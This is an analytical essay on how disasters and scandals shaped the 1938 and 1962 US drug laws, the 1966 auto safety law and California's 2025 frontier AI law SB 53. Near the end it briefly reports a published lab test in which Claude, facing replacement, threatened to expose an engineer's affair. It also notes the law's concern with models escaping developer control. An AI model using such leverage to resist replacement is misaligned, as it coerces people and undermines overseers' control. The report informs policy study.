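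Sulfanilamide was a new and very effective treatment for streptococcal infections. In 1937 the S.E. Massengill Company of Tennessee decided to sell it as a liquid, and its chemist dissolved it in diethylene glycol, a poisonous antifreeze chemical. The company checked the mixture's flavor, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. The victims, many of them children with sore throats, suffered for one to three weeks as their kidneys failed (Ballentine, *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, 1981). The mixture killed 71 adults and 34 children, according to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*.

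The FDA sent almost its entire field force of 239 inspectors and chemists to find the drug, and they and local officials recovered all but about 6 of the 240 gallons. Their only legal ground for seizing it was that an "elixir" must contain alcohol and this one did not. If Massengill had called it a "solution", the FDA could not have seized it. Walter Campbell, the head of the FDA, complained publicly of having to rely on a "technical and trivial charge of misbranding". He called for a law requiring all medicines to be safe when used as directed.

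The reform bills would have given the FDA better grounds for a seizure, but none would have made Massengill test the Elixir before selling it. Cavers admitted that the deaths might have happened even if Congress had enacted one of the bills. He thought a full licensing system would have protected consumers better, but concluded from the five-year fight that Congress would not have accepted one.

After the deaths, Copeland and Representative Virgil Chapman of Kentucky introduced separate bills to control new drugs before sale. The Senate passed Copeland's without debate, and a House committee put Chapman's version into the main bill. Under the new section, a company had to give the government its safety tests, the drug's composition, a description of how it made the drug, and samples of the product and label. Officials could refuse the application if the tests were inadequate or showed the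 drug to be unsafe. If they did not act within 60 days, or up to 180 if they extended the period, the company could start selling. They could also exempt drugs that qualified experts were using in experiments.

### How much the deaths changed the 1938 Act

The political scientists Daniel Carpenter and Gisela Sin examined the Act in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007). They took up what they called the tragedy narrative, an explanation of regulation that competes with capture theory. It holds that the public learns from a dramatic event what an unregulated market can do, and elected officials respond to the outcry. They drew on the records of the FDA, the congressional committees and the American Medical Association, and on Copeland's papers.

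Carpenter's later book, *Reputation and Power* (2010), argues that the usual account is wrong because it leaves out the FDA's role. As Melnick summarizes it, officials deliberately used the deaths to push a stalled bill and extend policies they had long favored. They also influenced which victims the public heard about. By Carpenter's account, the largest group of victims was African-American men who had taken the drug for venereal disease, but the FDA drew attention to a photogenic white girl from Oklahoma. The deaths therefore improved the officials' chances in Congress without changing their general aims.

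It is harder to say whether the deaths got the bill passed. Law, citing an earlier paper by Carpenter and Sin among other works, writes that public outcry was critical in breaking the deadlock. Cavers held the deaths directly responsible only for the new-drug section. The timing gives his view some support. The House did not act in a special session that fall, after the deaths. In March 1938 Congress settled the advertising dispute by giving the FTC responsibility for advertising in a separate law, and the House passed the main bill in June. By then the bill's supporters had lost their biggest fight and the deaths were still recent, so either could explain why the bill moved.

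Opponents also kept fighting the bill. Apple growers, who feared strict limits on insecticide residues, persuaded the House committee to let any federal district court block a regulation made under the law, and a milder version of that provision stayed in the Act. Cavers also thought that the public never followed the bill. Five months after it passed, consumer organizations were still writing to the FDA to ask what had become of it. The Elixir outraged people, but few of them seem to have connected it with Copeland's bill.

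The deaths had a much clearer effect on the law's content. They added drug testing before sale to a bill about labels, purity and advertising. They did less to restore the provisions that Copeland had traded away. Advertising stayed with the FTC and food grades stayed out, though House and Senate negotiators softened the limit on seizures. Without the deaths, Congress would probably still have passed some food and drug law, but not one that made companies test new drugs. The 1938 Act therefore supports the popular version of Wilson's claim less strongly than it first appears to.

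### Kefauver's hearings on drug prices

Senator Estes Kefauver, a Tennessee Democrat who chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, opened hearings on drug prices in December 1959. In one early example, his staff calculated that the Schering company charged druggists more than ten times what it paid for the material in a steroid tablet. The companies replied that such figures left out research and marketing. Kefauver argued that ordinary competition did not work for prescription drugs because the doctor who chose the drug did not pay for it.

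Kefauver's 1961 bill addressed the problem mainly through patents. A company would have had exclusive rights to a new drug for three years, and then would have had to license it to competitors for a royalty. The bill also restricted patents on slightly altered versions of existing drugs. From the beginning, it required companies to prove that their drugs were effective. This requirement had as much to do with value for money as with safety, because Kefauver thought patients were paying high prices for new products that worked no better than old ones.

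The costs would have fallen on a few large drug companies, which had an active trade association. The American Medical Association also objected to letting the FDA judge effectiveness, which it considered a matter for doctors. Patients were not organized. Small manufacturers of unbranded drugs would have gained from the licensing rule, but they had much less influence than the companies that held the patents.

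Two and a half years of hearings and headlines about drug prices did not overcome this opposition. Senators removed the bill's patent provisions in committee. In June 1962, aides to Judiciary Committee members met privately with administration officials and industry lawyers and weakened the rest of the bill. According to Richard Harris's *The Real Voice* (1964), nobody told Kefauver about the meeting, and he denounced the deal on the Senate floor.

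### Kelsey and thalidomide

Thalidomide was a sedative that companies sold widely in Europe, including for morning sickness. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States, and the FDA gave the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined the agency a month earlier. Under the 1938 law, Merrell could begin selling after 60 days if the FDA did nothing. Kelsey found the safety evidence inadequate and repeatedly asked for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. She grew more suspicious after reading a report in a British medical journal that the drug might damage nerves. Merrell complained to her superiors, but they supported her. According to Melnick, they had put her in the job because she was the kind of demanding, well-trained reviewer the agency wanted.

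In November 1961 the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide after doctors linked it to severe birth defects. The drug had harmed thousands of babies, most of them in Europe. Merrell withdrew its American application in March 1962, but it had already used the exemption for experimental drugs to distribute tablets to more than 1,000 American doctors. The FDA later counted 17 American children with birth defects from the drug.

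American officials therefore knew about the disaster well before the June meeting, but they weakened the bill anyway. The politics changed on July 15, 1962, when *The Washington Post* published a front-page story by Morton Mintz about Kelsey's refusal to approve the drug. The story made her famous. Melnick, following Carpenter, reports that congressional staff members who wanted a stronger law had given the story to the newspaper.

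This sequence shows the value of an entrepreneur better than the events of 1938 do. Thalidomide does not fit Birkland's strict definition of a focusing event, because officials learned of the harm months before most of the American public did. Kefauver's allies already had a bill, and they found a way to connect an overseas disaster to it. The story also had an American heroine and people in every state who had narrowly escaped harm, which made it easier for politicians to support the bill.

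### What thalidomide revived

President Kennedy, whose administration had taken part in the June meeting, now asked for a tougher bill. The Judiciary Committee rewrote its version in August, the Senate passed it 78 to 0, and Kennedy signed the final law on October 10.

The scandal benefited the provisions that gave the FDA control over new drugs. CEI's *Dying for Regulatory Reform* notes that under the 1938 law a company could sell a drug unless the FDA refused it. The 1962 law required the FDA's approval first. It also let the government suspend sales at once if a drug posed an imminent hazard, and gave the FDA more authority over clinical trials, including a general requirement that patients consent to taking an experimental drug. The clinical trial rules responded most directly to Merrell's distribution of thalidomide.

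Law adds that the FDA gained access to company records, the power to set manufacturing standards, and authority over prescription drug advertising. The advertising authority partly reversed the reformers' main defeat in 1938.

The scandal did not bring back the patent provisions. Kefauver proposed compulsory licensing again on the Senate floor, but the Senate set it aside. He did get a rule requiring labels and advertisements to show a drug's generic name in type at least half as large as the brand name, which might have helped doctors prescribe cheaper versions.

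Thalidomide made the bill much stronger and completed its shift from prices to safety and effectiveness, which had begun when the committee removed the patent provisions. As in 1938, the effect on passage is uncertain, because the weakened June bill might have become law without the scandal. The bill's supporters also made large concessions. The companies accepted much closer regulation of their products but kept the patents that had been Kefauver's main target.

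The 1962 law's most important new requirement, proof of effectiveness, did not address the cause of the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide was an effective sedative, but it was unsafe. The 1938 law had already given Kelsey enough power to keep it off the market, so requiring proof of effectiveness would not have protected anyone else. Wilson expected entrepreneurial campaigns to produce such mismatches, although here the campaign took a remedy that already existed and attached it to a disaster with a different cause.

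The connection is partly defensible, because a reviewer cannot decide whether a drug's risk is acceptable without knowing what the drug does. A doctor may reasonably give a dangerous drug to a patient with cancer but not to someone who has trouble sleeping. Melnick reports Carpenter's finding that the FDA had reasoned this way before 1962 and was already considering effectiveness when it judged safety. If so, the new effectiveness requirement largely wrote existing practice into law. The FDA also determined much of what the requirement came to mean. Congress had asked for "well-controlled investigations" but gave little further guidance, and agency scientists took the phrase to mean trials that assign patients at random to the drug or a placebo, without telling doctors or patients who receives which.

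### The dispute over costs

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman published an influential estimate of how much the 1962 law had hurt patients. He compared the number of new drugs introduced after the law with the number expected from earlier trends, and tried to put a dollar value on what patients had lost. Introductions of entirely new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year to about 16. Peltzman found little evidence that drugs introduced after the law were more effective than earlier ones, and concluded that the law hurt patients about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on their drug purchases.

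Peter Temin, an economic historian, replied in 1980 that much of the decline had occurred before 1962. If so, the law could not have caused all of it. Law writes that more recent work, including a 1981 study by Steven Wiggins, again found that the approval process reduced the supply of new medicines. So the law probably slowed the introduction of new drugs, but Peltzman's figure depends on how many would have appeared without it and how many of those would have worked.

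The estimate also depends on how well the market punished companies for selling poor drugs, and some evidence suggests it did not do this well. According to a Cato Institute article, manufacturers generally made broader claims and disclosed fewer hazards in Latin America, where they faced less regulation, than in the United States.

If Peltzman was right, patients bore part of the burden that seemed to fall on the companies. Established companies might have gained, since Law notes that expensive approval requirements can keep out newer products. That would make the 1962 law look less like entrepreneurial politics and more like client politics. But the companies could not have known in 1962 what economists would later estimate. They expected the law to hurt them and fought it, so entrepreneurial politics still seems to explain better how the law passed.

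The fear of disaster that Wilson saw in agencies explains why the FDA might be too cautious even if the companies had no influence over it. To an FDA official, as DeLong reports, a disaster means babies harmed by thalidomide or an approved drug that turns out to cause cancer. Officials don't count the deaths of patients whom an unapproved drug might have saved, because nobody can be sure who they were. Officials are also more likely to be honored for keeping a drug off the market, as Kelsey was when Kennedy gave her a medal, than for approving a good drug six months early.

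The harm from delay becomes more visible when the patients who suffer it organize. During the AIDS epidemic of the 1980s, critics condemned the FDA for keeping experimental treatments from dying people. Melnick reports Carpenter's view that many of these critics were really attacking the Reagan administration and overlooked how flexible the agency had been. But AIDS patients were part of a longer trend, in which patient groups allied with medical specialists multiplied and the FDA came under lasting pressure to make drugs available sooner.

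## The auto safety law of 1966

In 1966 Congress gave the federal government the power to set safety standards for new cars. The drug laws of 1938 and 1962 had each followed a medical disaster, but no single disaster preceded this law. Crashes had killed about 1.5 million Americans between 1900 and 1964, nearly always a few at a time. The closest thing to a focusing event was a scandal in March 1966, when General Motors (GM) admitted that it had ordered an investigation of Ralph Nader, a critic of its cars. The scandal revealed nothing new about the cars.

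### A familiar death toll

The number of traffic deaths had been public for decades. In 1946 President Truman warned a highway safety conference that the federal government could not "stand idly by" if the toll went unchecked, according to the Federal Highway Administration. Deaths reached a record 41,000 in 1962, according to a U.S. Department of Transportation history, and 49,000 in 1965. Part of the increase came from more driving. Wilson and DiIulio's textbook is right that deaths per mile had fallen over the long run, but the rate rose slightly in 1962, from 5.2 to 5.3 per 100 million miles.

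The federal government regulated the safety of trains, planes and ships but left cars to the states. More than half the states had no law on vehicle inspection, according to the Levin Center's *Abraham Ribicoff and the Traffic Safety Hearings* (2022). The car companies said that drivers and bad roads caused accidents, and state officials accepted this. Truman's failed proposals as a senator had dealt with vehicle registration and drivers' licenses. The companies also thought safety was bad for business. In 1956 Ford advertised a car with extra safety features, but it sold poorly. Weingroff (2021) writes in *A Moment in Time* that the industry then dropped safety from its sales pitches.

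### Moving the blame from drivers to cars

Researchers who studied crash injuries described two collisions in a crash. The car hits something, and then the people inside hit the car. A driver's mistake may cause the first collision, but the design of the steering column, dashboard and door locks affects whether anyone survives the second. Reformers could therefore agree that drivers caused most accidents and still hold carmakers responsible for many of the deaths.

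Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a future senator, wrote a magazine article in April 1959 arguing that engineers already knew how to make cars safer. Ralph Nader, then a young lawyer, published a similar article the same month. Moynihan later became assistant secretary of labor and in 1964 hired Nader as a part-time consultant at $50 a day. Nader relied on research at the federal Bureau of Public Roads, which found that most accidents involved ordinary, responsible people driving near the limits of their ability. He told senators that a car should be a "second line of defense" even for people who were drunk or looking out of the window.

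Research that blamed the car instead of the driver changed who would pay for safety. Driver training and licensing cost every motorist a little, while design standards put the immediate cost on four large companies. This moved the issue toward entrepreneurial politics, which supports Cameron's point that who bears the costs can change during a political fight.

Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* appeared in November 1965. It attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, a sporty GM model that Nader said could skid out of control and roll over. It also attacked the established highway safety groups. Nader accused the car and insurance industries of financing these groups because it was cheaper than building safer cars. At first the book sold steadily but not spectacularly.

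### The hearings and the president's bill

Senator Abraham Ribicoff, a Connecticut Democrat, had campaigned for traffic safety as governor. In March 1965 he opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety, with Nader as an unpaid adviser. Over the next year his subcommittee held 11 hearings, questioned 46 witnesses and collected 1,600 pages of testimony. Both men were policy entrepreneurs, Ribicoff inside Congress and Nader outside it.

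President Johnson supported auto safety legislation in his 1966 State of the Union address, and his allies introduced a bill on March 2, according to the Association of Centers for the Study of Congress. The administration expected Congress to object to regulating car companies. Instead, according to the Levin Center, members complained that the bill was too slow because it required no new safety features before the 1970 models. Ribicoff asked whether the country was going to watch the companies build 50 million more cars without any safety rules.

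### The investigation of Nader

Shortly before the book came out, GM hired a lawyer, who hired private detectives to find something that would discredit its author, Ralph Nader. The detectives asked Nader's friends and relatives why he was unmarried and whether his Lebanese parentage had made him anti-Semitic. He also received harassing phone calls and suspected that young women who approached him were trying to compromise him. GM denied using women as bait.

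On February 11, 1966, the day after Nader testified to the subcommittee, two men followed him into a Senate office building and made a guard suspicious. When the subcommittee's staff director, Jerome Sonosky, heard about it, he told Ribicoff, "Senator, I think a strong auto safety bill has been passed." Newspapers covered the story. On March 9 GM acknowledged a "routine investigation" into whether Nader was working for people suing the company over the Corvair.

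James Roche, the head of GM, apologized to Nader at a nationally televised hearing on March 22. According to *Corporate Abuses, Consumer Power* (2004), Nader told the senators that in a just society "responsibility shall lie where the power of decision rests", but that large corporations sheltered the people who made the decisions. The publicity made his book a bestseller.

The most damaging evidence emerged after the law had passed. Nader sued GM that November, and his lawyers learned that the detective had secretly recorded the instructions he was given. GM's lawyer had told the detective that the company wanted to get Nader "out of their hair, and to shut him up". GM settled for $425,000 in 1970 without admitting wrongdoing, and Nader promised to spend what remained after expenses on monitoring GM.

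### Whether the scandal caused the law

Congress moved quickly after the apology. The Senate Commerce Committee strengthened the bill and approved it unanimously in June. The full Senate passed it 76 to 0 after spending six hours on it and a companion bill on state highway programs. In August the House passed a still stronger version, 317 to 0, and most of that version survived negotiations with the Senate. The House approved the final text 365 to 0, and Johnson signed it on September 9.

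But the push for a law began before the scandal. Ribicoff had been holding hearings for a year, and Johnson had sent his bill to Congress a week before GM's admission. Even Sonosky, who knew in February that someone was following Nader, expected the news to help in "strengthening" the bill, which implies he thought some bill would pass anyway.

The law did become much stronger, most clearly in its timetable. The final Act required the first standards by January 31, 1967, let federal inspectors into factories, and made companies notify owners of safety defects. *Automotive News*, a trade paper, wrote that the law was much stronger than anyone could have imagined 15 months earlier. But those 15 months included most of Ribicoff's hearings and the publication of Nader's book, so the change can't be attributed to the scandal alone.

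The companies' political weakness offers another explanation. One history of auto safety describes the Act as a failure of corporate strategy as much as a success for consumers, according to an abstract published by NCJRS (1989), a library service of the Justice Department. The four big automakers had little presence in Washington, though they did have a trade association, and Nader (2006), in *NHTSA's Past and Potential*, recalls months of battles with their lawyer, Lloyd Cutler. About one American in six worked in or for the industry, so it could have mobilized many voters. But it had never faced federal safety regulation and had not prepared for it. GM then gave its opponents a villain, which Wilson thought an entrepreneurial campaign needs.

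The scandal probably strengthened the law and sped its passage, but it is less likely to have decided whether Congress passed a law at all. Wilson and DiIulio were therefore right that no crisis produced the 1966 law, but they leave out a scandal that helped. The law only modestly supports the popular version of Wilson's claim, because a president had already taken up the cause.

### Experiments on scandals

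Historical cases cannot easily show whether news of a scandal changes what people want from government, because so much else happens at the same time. *Banklash* (Culpepper, Jung and Lee 2024) tested this with experiments on bank scandals in Australia, France, Germany, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and the United States. In early 2020, the researchers randomly assigned about 17,500 people to read different news articles. Some read about a real scandal at a large bank in their country, and a control group read ordinary business news about a company that was not a bank. Everyone then answered six questions about regulating banks, such as whether executives who take reckless risks should go to jail.

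The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 1 to 5, with higher scores indicating more support for stricter rules. The five versions of the scandal article raised the average score by 0.10 to 0.13 points, or 13% to 17% of a standard deviation. An article focused on one victim raised support about as much as a plain account of the scandal. A flattering article about a bank did not significantly lower support.

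The researchers repeated the experiment later that year with different banks and scandals, using an article that portrayed regulators and politicians as too close to the banks. The average effect was smaller, at 0.06 points. In the United States, the first set of articles had a significant effect but the second did not, which Culpepper and colleagues attribute partly to the 2020 election campaign. Neither set had a significant effect in Switzerland, where people trusted big banks more.

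A related project report on CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, says that the articles worked by making readers angry. That could help explain why GM's conduct mattered even though it wasn't evidence about the Corvair, but none of the experiments tested a scandal of this kind. Trust was also different in 1966, when 58% of Americans had "a great deal of confidence" in major companies, according to The New York Review of Books. In 1972, only 29% did. If scandals mainly activate distrust that people already feel, as the Swiss result may suggest, the effect in 1966 could have been smaller. It could also have been larger, because GM's behavior was more of a surprise.

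A more important limit is that the experiments measured opinions, not how much people cared about the issue or whether legislators acted. An experiment that pays people to read an article also cannot show how many of them would have noticed it in the news.

Case studies fill part of this gap. In *The Art of the Shitty Deal*, Culpepper and Lee found that the hearings before the Dodd–Frank financial reform of 2010 gave reporters a clear story and made Goldman Sachs and its chief executive the face of finance, much as Ribicoff's televised hearing had done with GM and Roche. Republican senators then dropped their filibuster. But their later work suggests that a scandal has less effect when the parties interpret it differently. Prospect's review of their book gives the example of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose collapse in 2022 never produced a shared account of what had gone wrong. Auto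 safety had support from both parties in 1966, so legislators had less reason to dispute what GM's conduct meant.

### From standards to recalls

The new agency, which became the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), was supposed to make companies develop safety features they would not otherwise have built. The Act also let it oversee recalls of defective cars, but nobody expected much from this power because defects caused few accidents. By the mid-1980s the agency had largely stopped issuing major standards and was concentrating on recalls. In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, Mashaw and Harfst (2017) attribute this reversal to how courts, Congress and presidents treated the two powers.

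Companies could challenge a standard in court before it took effect, and NHTSA lost six of the ten cases on its rules between 1968 and 1978. Judges wanted evidence that a technology would work on real roads, which the agency could not easily provide when few companies had installed it. The courts required much less proof in recall cases, where the government had to show only that a safety-related part had failed more than a trivial number of times, without proving why it failed or finding anyone it had injured.

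Congress turned against standards after a fight over seat belts. A 1972 court decision blocked most of a rule meant to bring in air bags and automatic belts, but it left one alternative in place, the ignition interlock, which stopped a car from starting until its occupants buckled up. Companies installed it in 1974 models. Safety advocates estimated that interlocks might save 10,000 lives a year, but drivers hated them and flooded Congress with complaints. In 1974, Congress banned the requirement, along with any belt warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The same law made companies repair recalled cars for free. President Ford signed it, and his statement acknowledged that the most recent annual death toll was more than 56,000 (Ford Library, 1974).

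Wilson's table helps explain this. The interlock shifted part of the burden from a few companies to millions of drivers. Although that burden was diffuse, drivers felt it every time they started the car, and they could easily write an angry letter to Congress. A free repair has the opposite effect, since an identifiable owner benefits and the company pays.

The Reagan administration rescinded or relaxed many of the remaining rules in the early 1980s, though the Supreme Court unanimously overturned the administration's repeal of the air bag and automatic belt standard. NHTSA's political appointees delayed new rules by asking for more research. One administrator kept sending back a proposal for a child-safety hook that cost a dollar, asking for one that cost 97 cents. Nearly a third of the professional staff left. In the House, John Dingell, a powerful Democratic committee chairman whose district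 included Ford's headquarters, blocked efforts to revive the agency's rulemaking.

NHTSA began issuing more significant rules again after 2002, but most required features companies were already installing or planned to install. Recalls grew from 162 million vehicles and pieces of equipment in the agency's first two decades to 641 million in the next three.

The law professor Cary Coglianese disputed parts of this history in Senate testimony in 2013. He agreed that the number of rules had fallen, from about 49 a year in the first decade to 19 in the second. But he argued that NHTSA kept issuing a substantial body of rules and that recalls did not increase after the agency's defeats in court. Mashaw and Harfst reply that the number of rules is a poor measure of their importance. In NHTSA's own study, seven standards that originated in the early 1970s or before accounted for 97.5% of the lives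 its rules saved in 2002. This is good evidence for their view, although the agency later strengthened some of those standards.

The number of lives saved is also in dispute. The Center for Auto Safety, an advocacy group, credits the 1966 changes with saving more than 3.5 million lives by 2014. NHTSA estimated that safety technology, including features that companies added voluntarily, saved about 329,000 lives between 1960 and 2002. The death rate for people in cars and light trucks fell from 4.57 per 100 million miles in 1966 to 1.25 in 2002, but the agency estimated that it would have fallen to 2.18 without any of that technology. The greatest gains came from seat belts, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) also discusses. Cars had belts before the 1966 Act, but the belts saved many more lives once laws required people to wear them.

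### Whether the companies captured the agency

An agency that mostly requires companies to do what they already do seems to fit Bernstein's prediction of eventual surrender to the industry. But in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990), Mashaw and Harfst blame the legal environment, not industry pressure, for the change from standards to recalls.

Industry pressure is hard to separate from the legal environment, because companies and their trade associations brought 12 of the 17 court challenges to NHTSA's rules in the agency's first 20 years. One executive reportedly said that tying up the agency in little things kept it from getting to the big ones. But NHTSA kept fighting the companies in court and pressing them to recall millions of cars, which a captured agency would not have done. The companies defeated its rules from outside before they had much influence over the agency itself.

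Wilson's account fits better than Bernstein's because Wilson expected an agency's independence to depend on its allies. Consumer advocates and reporters continued to support NHTSA, but it lost many court cases in the 1970s and then lost the support of the White House and a key committee chairman. The law also gave it less protection than environmental laws gave the Environmental Protection Agency. Courts could overturn NHTSA's standards, but without a deadline in the statute they seldom forced the agency to issue a standard.

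Recalls kept their political support partly because they resemble small scandals, with a named company and a defect that anyone can understand. A company that conceals a defect risks fines, congressional hearings and accusations of a cover-up. The safety benefits are less certain. In one economic model, recalls reduced accidents in the affected car models by about 10%, but a 2008 federal survey attributed only 2.4% of accidents to the condition of the vehicle. The researchers who helped start the campaign for the 1966 law wanted cars that would protect people after a driver made a mistake, and repairing a defective part seldom does that.

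## California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, California's frontier AI safety law, on September 29, 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes it as the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco who had tried once before to regulate frontier developers, wrote the bill. California passed the law before any disaster of the kind it addresses, whereas Congress did not regulate the design of cars until Americans had been dying in crashes for more than 60 years.

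### What the law requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers any company that trains a general-purpose AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. Most of its duties fall only on a "large frontier developer", a covered company that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. The San Francisco Public Press identified five covered companies in the Bay Area: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI.

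The law deals with "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

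A large frontier developer must:

- publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to explain how the company tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, uses outside evaluators and protects its model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) from theft.
- publish a summary of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model.
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.
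- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.
- give employees who work on these risks an anonymous way to raise concerns. No frontier developer, large or small, may retaliate against such employees for reporting a serious danger to the authorities.

None of this sets a standard for how safe a model has to be. Each developer decides what precautions to take and must then follow what it has published. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the penalty does not apply to them.

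The law also creates no new liability for harm, as Senator Scott Wiener's *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING* points out. If a model helped kill 50 people, its developer would owe nothing under SB 53 as long as it had met its publishing and reporting duties and followed its own framework.

### What Wiener removed

Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have made developers take specific precautions and barred them from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, after 165 companies and organizations registered opposition.

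The table compares that bill with two versions of its successor. It draws on the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and the committee's analysis from that September.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 after the July amendments | SB 53 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Release of a dangerous model** | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | Allowed if the developer publishes its reasons | Allowed if the developer publishes a summary of its risk assessments |
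| **Ability to shut a model down** | Required | Developer must disclose whether it has it | No requirement |
| **Outside audits** | Required | Annual from 2030 | None |
| **Size threshold, besides computing power** | $100 million in training costs | $100 million in revenue | $500 million in revenue for most duties |
| **Maximum penalty** | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat offenses | $10 million | $1 million |

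The ban on release could have cost developers the most, since a company that held back a new model for six months could lose far more in sales than it would spend on paperwork. Wiener also dropped the proposed state board to oversee developers and the requirement that data centers check whether customers were training powerful models. He kept the published safety plans, the whistleblower protections and a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

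CalCompute gave the bill some concentrated benefits. The University of California, which would probably host the cluster, supported the bill. But the CalCompute section takes effect only if the state funds it.

Wiener also introduced the bill's provisions in stages. The version the Senate considered in spring 2025 dealt only with whistleblowers and CalCompute. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53 (Wiener)* recorded no timely opposition to it, and the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May. Wiener added the duties on developers in July, when the bill was already in the Assembly. According to the bill history in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), the Senate then voted only on whether to accept the Assembly's changes, so the new duties did not need a Senate committee's approval.

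### The governor's working group

After the 2024 veto, Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a better approach. Its leaders were Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist; Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment; and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* on June 17, 2025. It endorsed no particular bill, but recommended a "trust but verify" approach that included disclosure of developers' safety practices, outside evaluation of models, incident reporting and stronger whistleblower protection.

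The report may have mattered most for its effect on Newsom. His veto message had said that regulation should rest on "empirical evidence and science", and he now had a report on the evidence from experts he had chosen. Wiener announced his expanded bill three weeks later and presented it as following their advice. Newsom could still have vetoed it, but he would have had to explain what was wrong with his own experts' recommendations.

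The working group also cited scandals in other industries, describing how tobacco companies had hidden what they knew about lung cancer and how energy companies had kept internal forecasts of the damage their products could cause. These examples gave legislators a reason not to rely on voluntary disclosure, even though no AI developer had done anything comparable. The group also quoted AI developers, including OpenAI, which had written in April 2025 that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Such statements made it harder for the industry to dismiss the danger as science fiction.

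Wiener departed from the report by setting a revenue threshold in SB 53. The group had warned against thresholds based on a company's size, because a small company can build a powerful model, as the Chinese developer DeepSeek had shown. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups quoted this passage against the bill. But the threshold spared small companies the cost of complying, and some of them had criticized SB 1047.

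### Why the audits came and went

On July 16, 2025, the Assembly privacy committee added a requirement that outside auditors check each year whether developers followed their safety plans. The committee argued that the public should not expect companies to assess themselves honestly, just as teachers do not let students grade their own exams. It also relied on the working group's view that developers cannot fully understand their models' risks on their own. The committee acknowledged that it was acting early, writing that accountability "should not hinge on a catastrophic safety incident." The requirement would not begin until 2030 because few qualified AI auditors existed.

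The negotiated amendments of September 5 dropped the audit requirement, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, cut the maximum penalty by 90% and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. The July version would have required developers to report any theft of a model's weights, but the final law requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury.

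The committee attributed these changes to "opposition concerns", but nobody has publicly said who asked for the audits to be removed. Wiener's spokesman told the San Francisco Public Press that the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups and academics had all taken part in the discussions. Encode, which co-sponsored the bill, also said that the governor's office had helped shape the final amendments, according to CalMatters' *Require AI to test for 'catastrophic' risk*. Wiener may therefore have dropped the audits mainly to get Newsom's signature. Audit fees would have been small for companies of this size, but an auditor could have told the state that a developer was breaking its own rules.

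### Supporters and opponents

The advocacy groups Encode, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Labor unions, AI safety organizations and the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media also supported it. So both sides were somewhat organized before the July expansion, although the public that stood to benefit was not.

Anthropic was the only large developer to support the bill publicly. It had given Wiener's office technical help, and it endorsed the bill on September 8, three days after the final amendments. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the bill balanced safety and progress. In its letter to legislators, Anthropic argued that developers could be tempted to cut back their safety and disclosure programs to compete, and that a law would create a level playing field. A level playing field is a concentrated benefit as well as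 a public one, because a company that already publishes its safety plans gains if its rivals have to do the same.

OpenAI wrote to Newsom in August asking California to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks in place of state rules. CalMatters listed OpenAI among the bill's opponents. Google took no public position. Meta launched a super PAC to resist AI regulation.

By September 11, the committee had listed five business groups against the bill, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group. Four more, including TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless Wiener amended it further. They wanted developers to have 60 days to correct violations before facing a fine, and called a $1 million penalty excessive for what might be a paperwork error.

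Nine registered opponents is far fewer than 165, though a trade group can speak for hundreds of companies. Most of the drop probably came before the September concessions. In mid-July, before the committee added the audits, it had named only two outright opponents, along with a coalition of trade groups asking for amendments. Replacing SB 1047's direct controls with disclosure therefore seems to have removed most of the opposition before the bargaining over audits began.

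The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 7 on September 12, and the Senate agreed to the changes 29 to 8 the next day. No senator had voted against the narrower version in May, so the eight votes against the final bill suggest that the duties on developers still lost it some support.

### Whether a scandal or crisis helped

Before the final votes, supporters had no accident or attack to cite like the Elixir deaths that preceded the 1938 drug law, so they relied on forecasts and laboratory tests. The committee described one test in which Anthropic's Claude model received information that engineers planned to replace it and that one of them was having an affair, and then threatened to expose the affair. Such results may have persuaded some legislators, but Anthropic had published this one itself and nobody had been hurt.

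The closest parallel to General Motors' investigation of Ralph Nader was OpenAI's serving of subpoenas on supporters of the bill, including Encode and a watchdog group called the Midas Project. The recipients said OpenAI demanded their private communications about the legislation, and they called this intimidation. OpenAI said it was preserving evidence for its legal dispute with Elon Musk. The accusations became public too late to help the bill pass; The Decoder covered them after Newsom had signed it.

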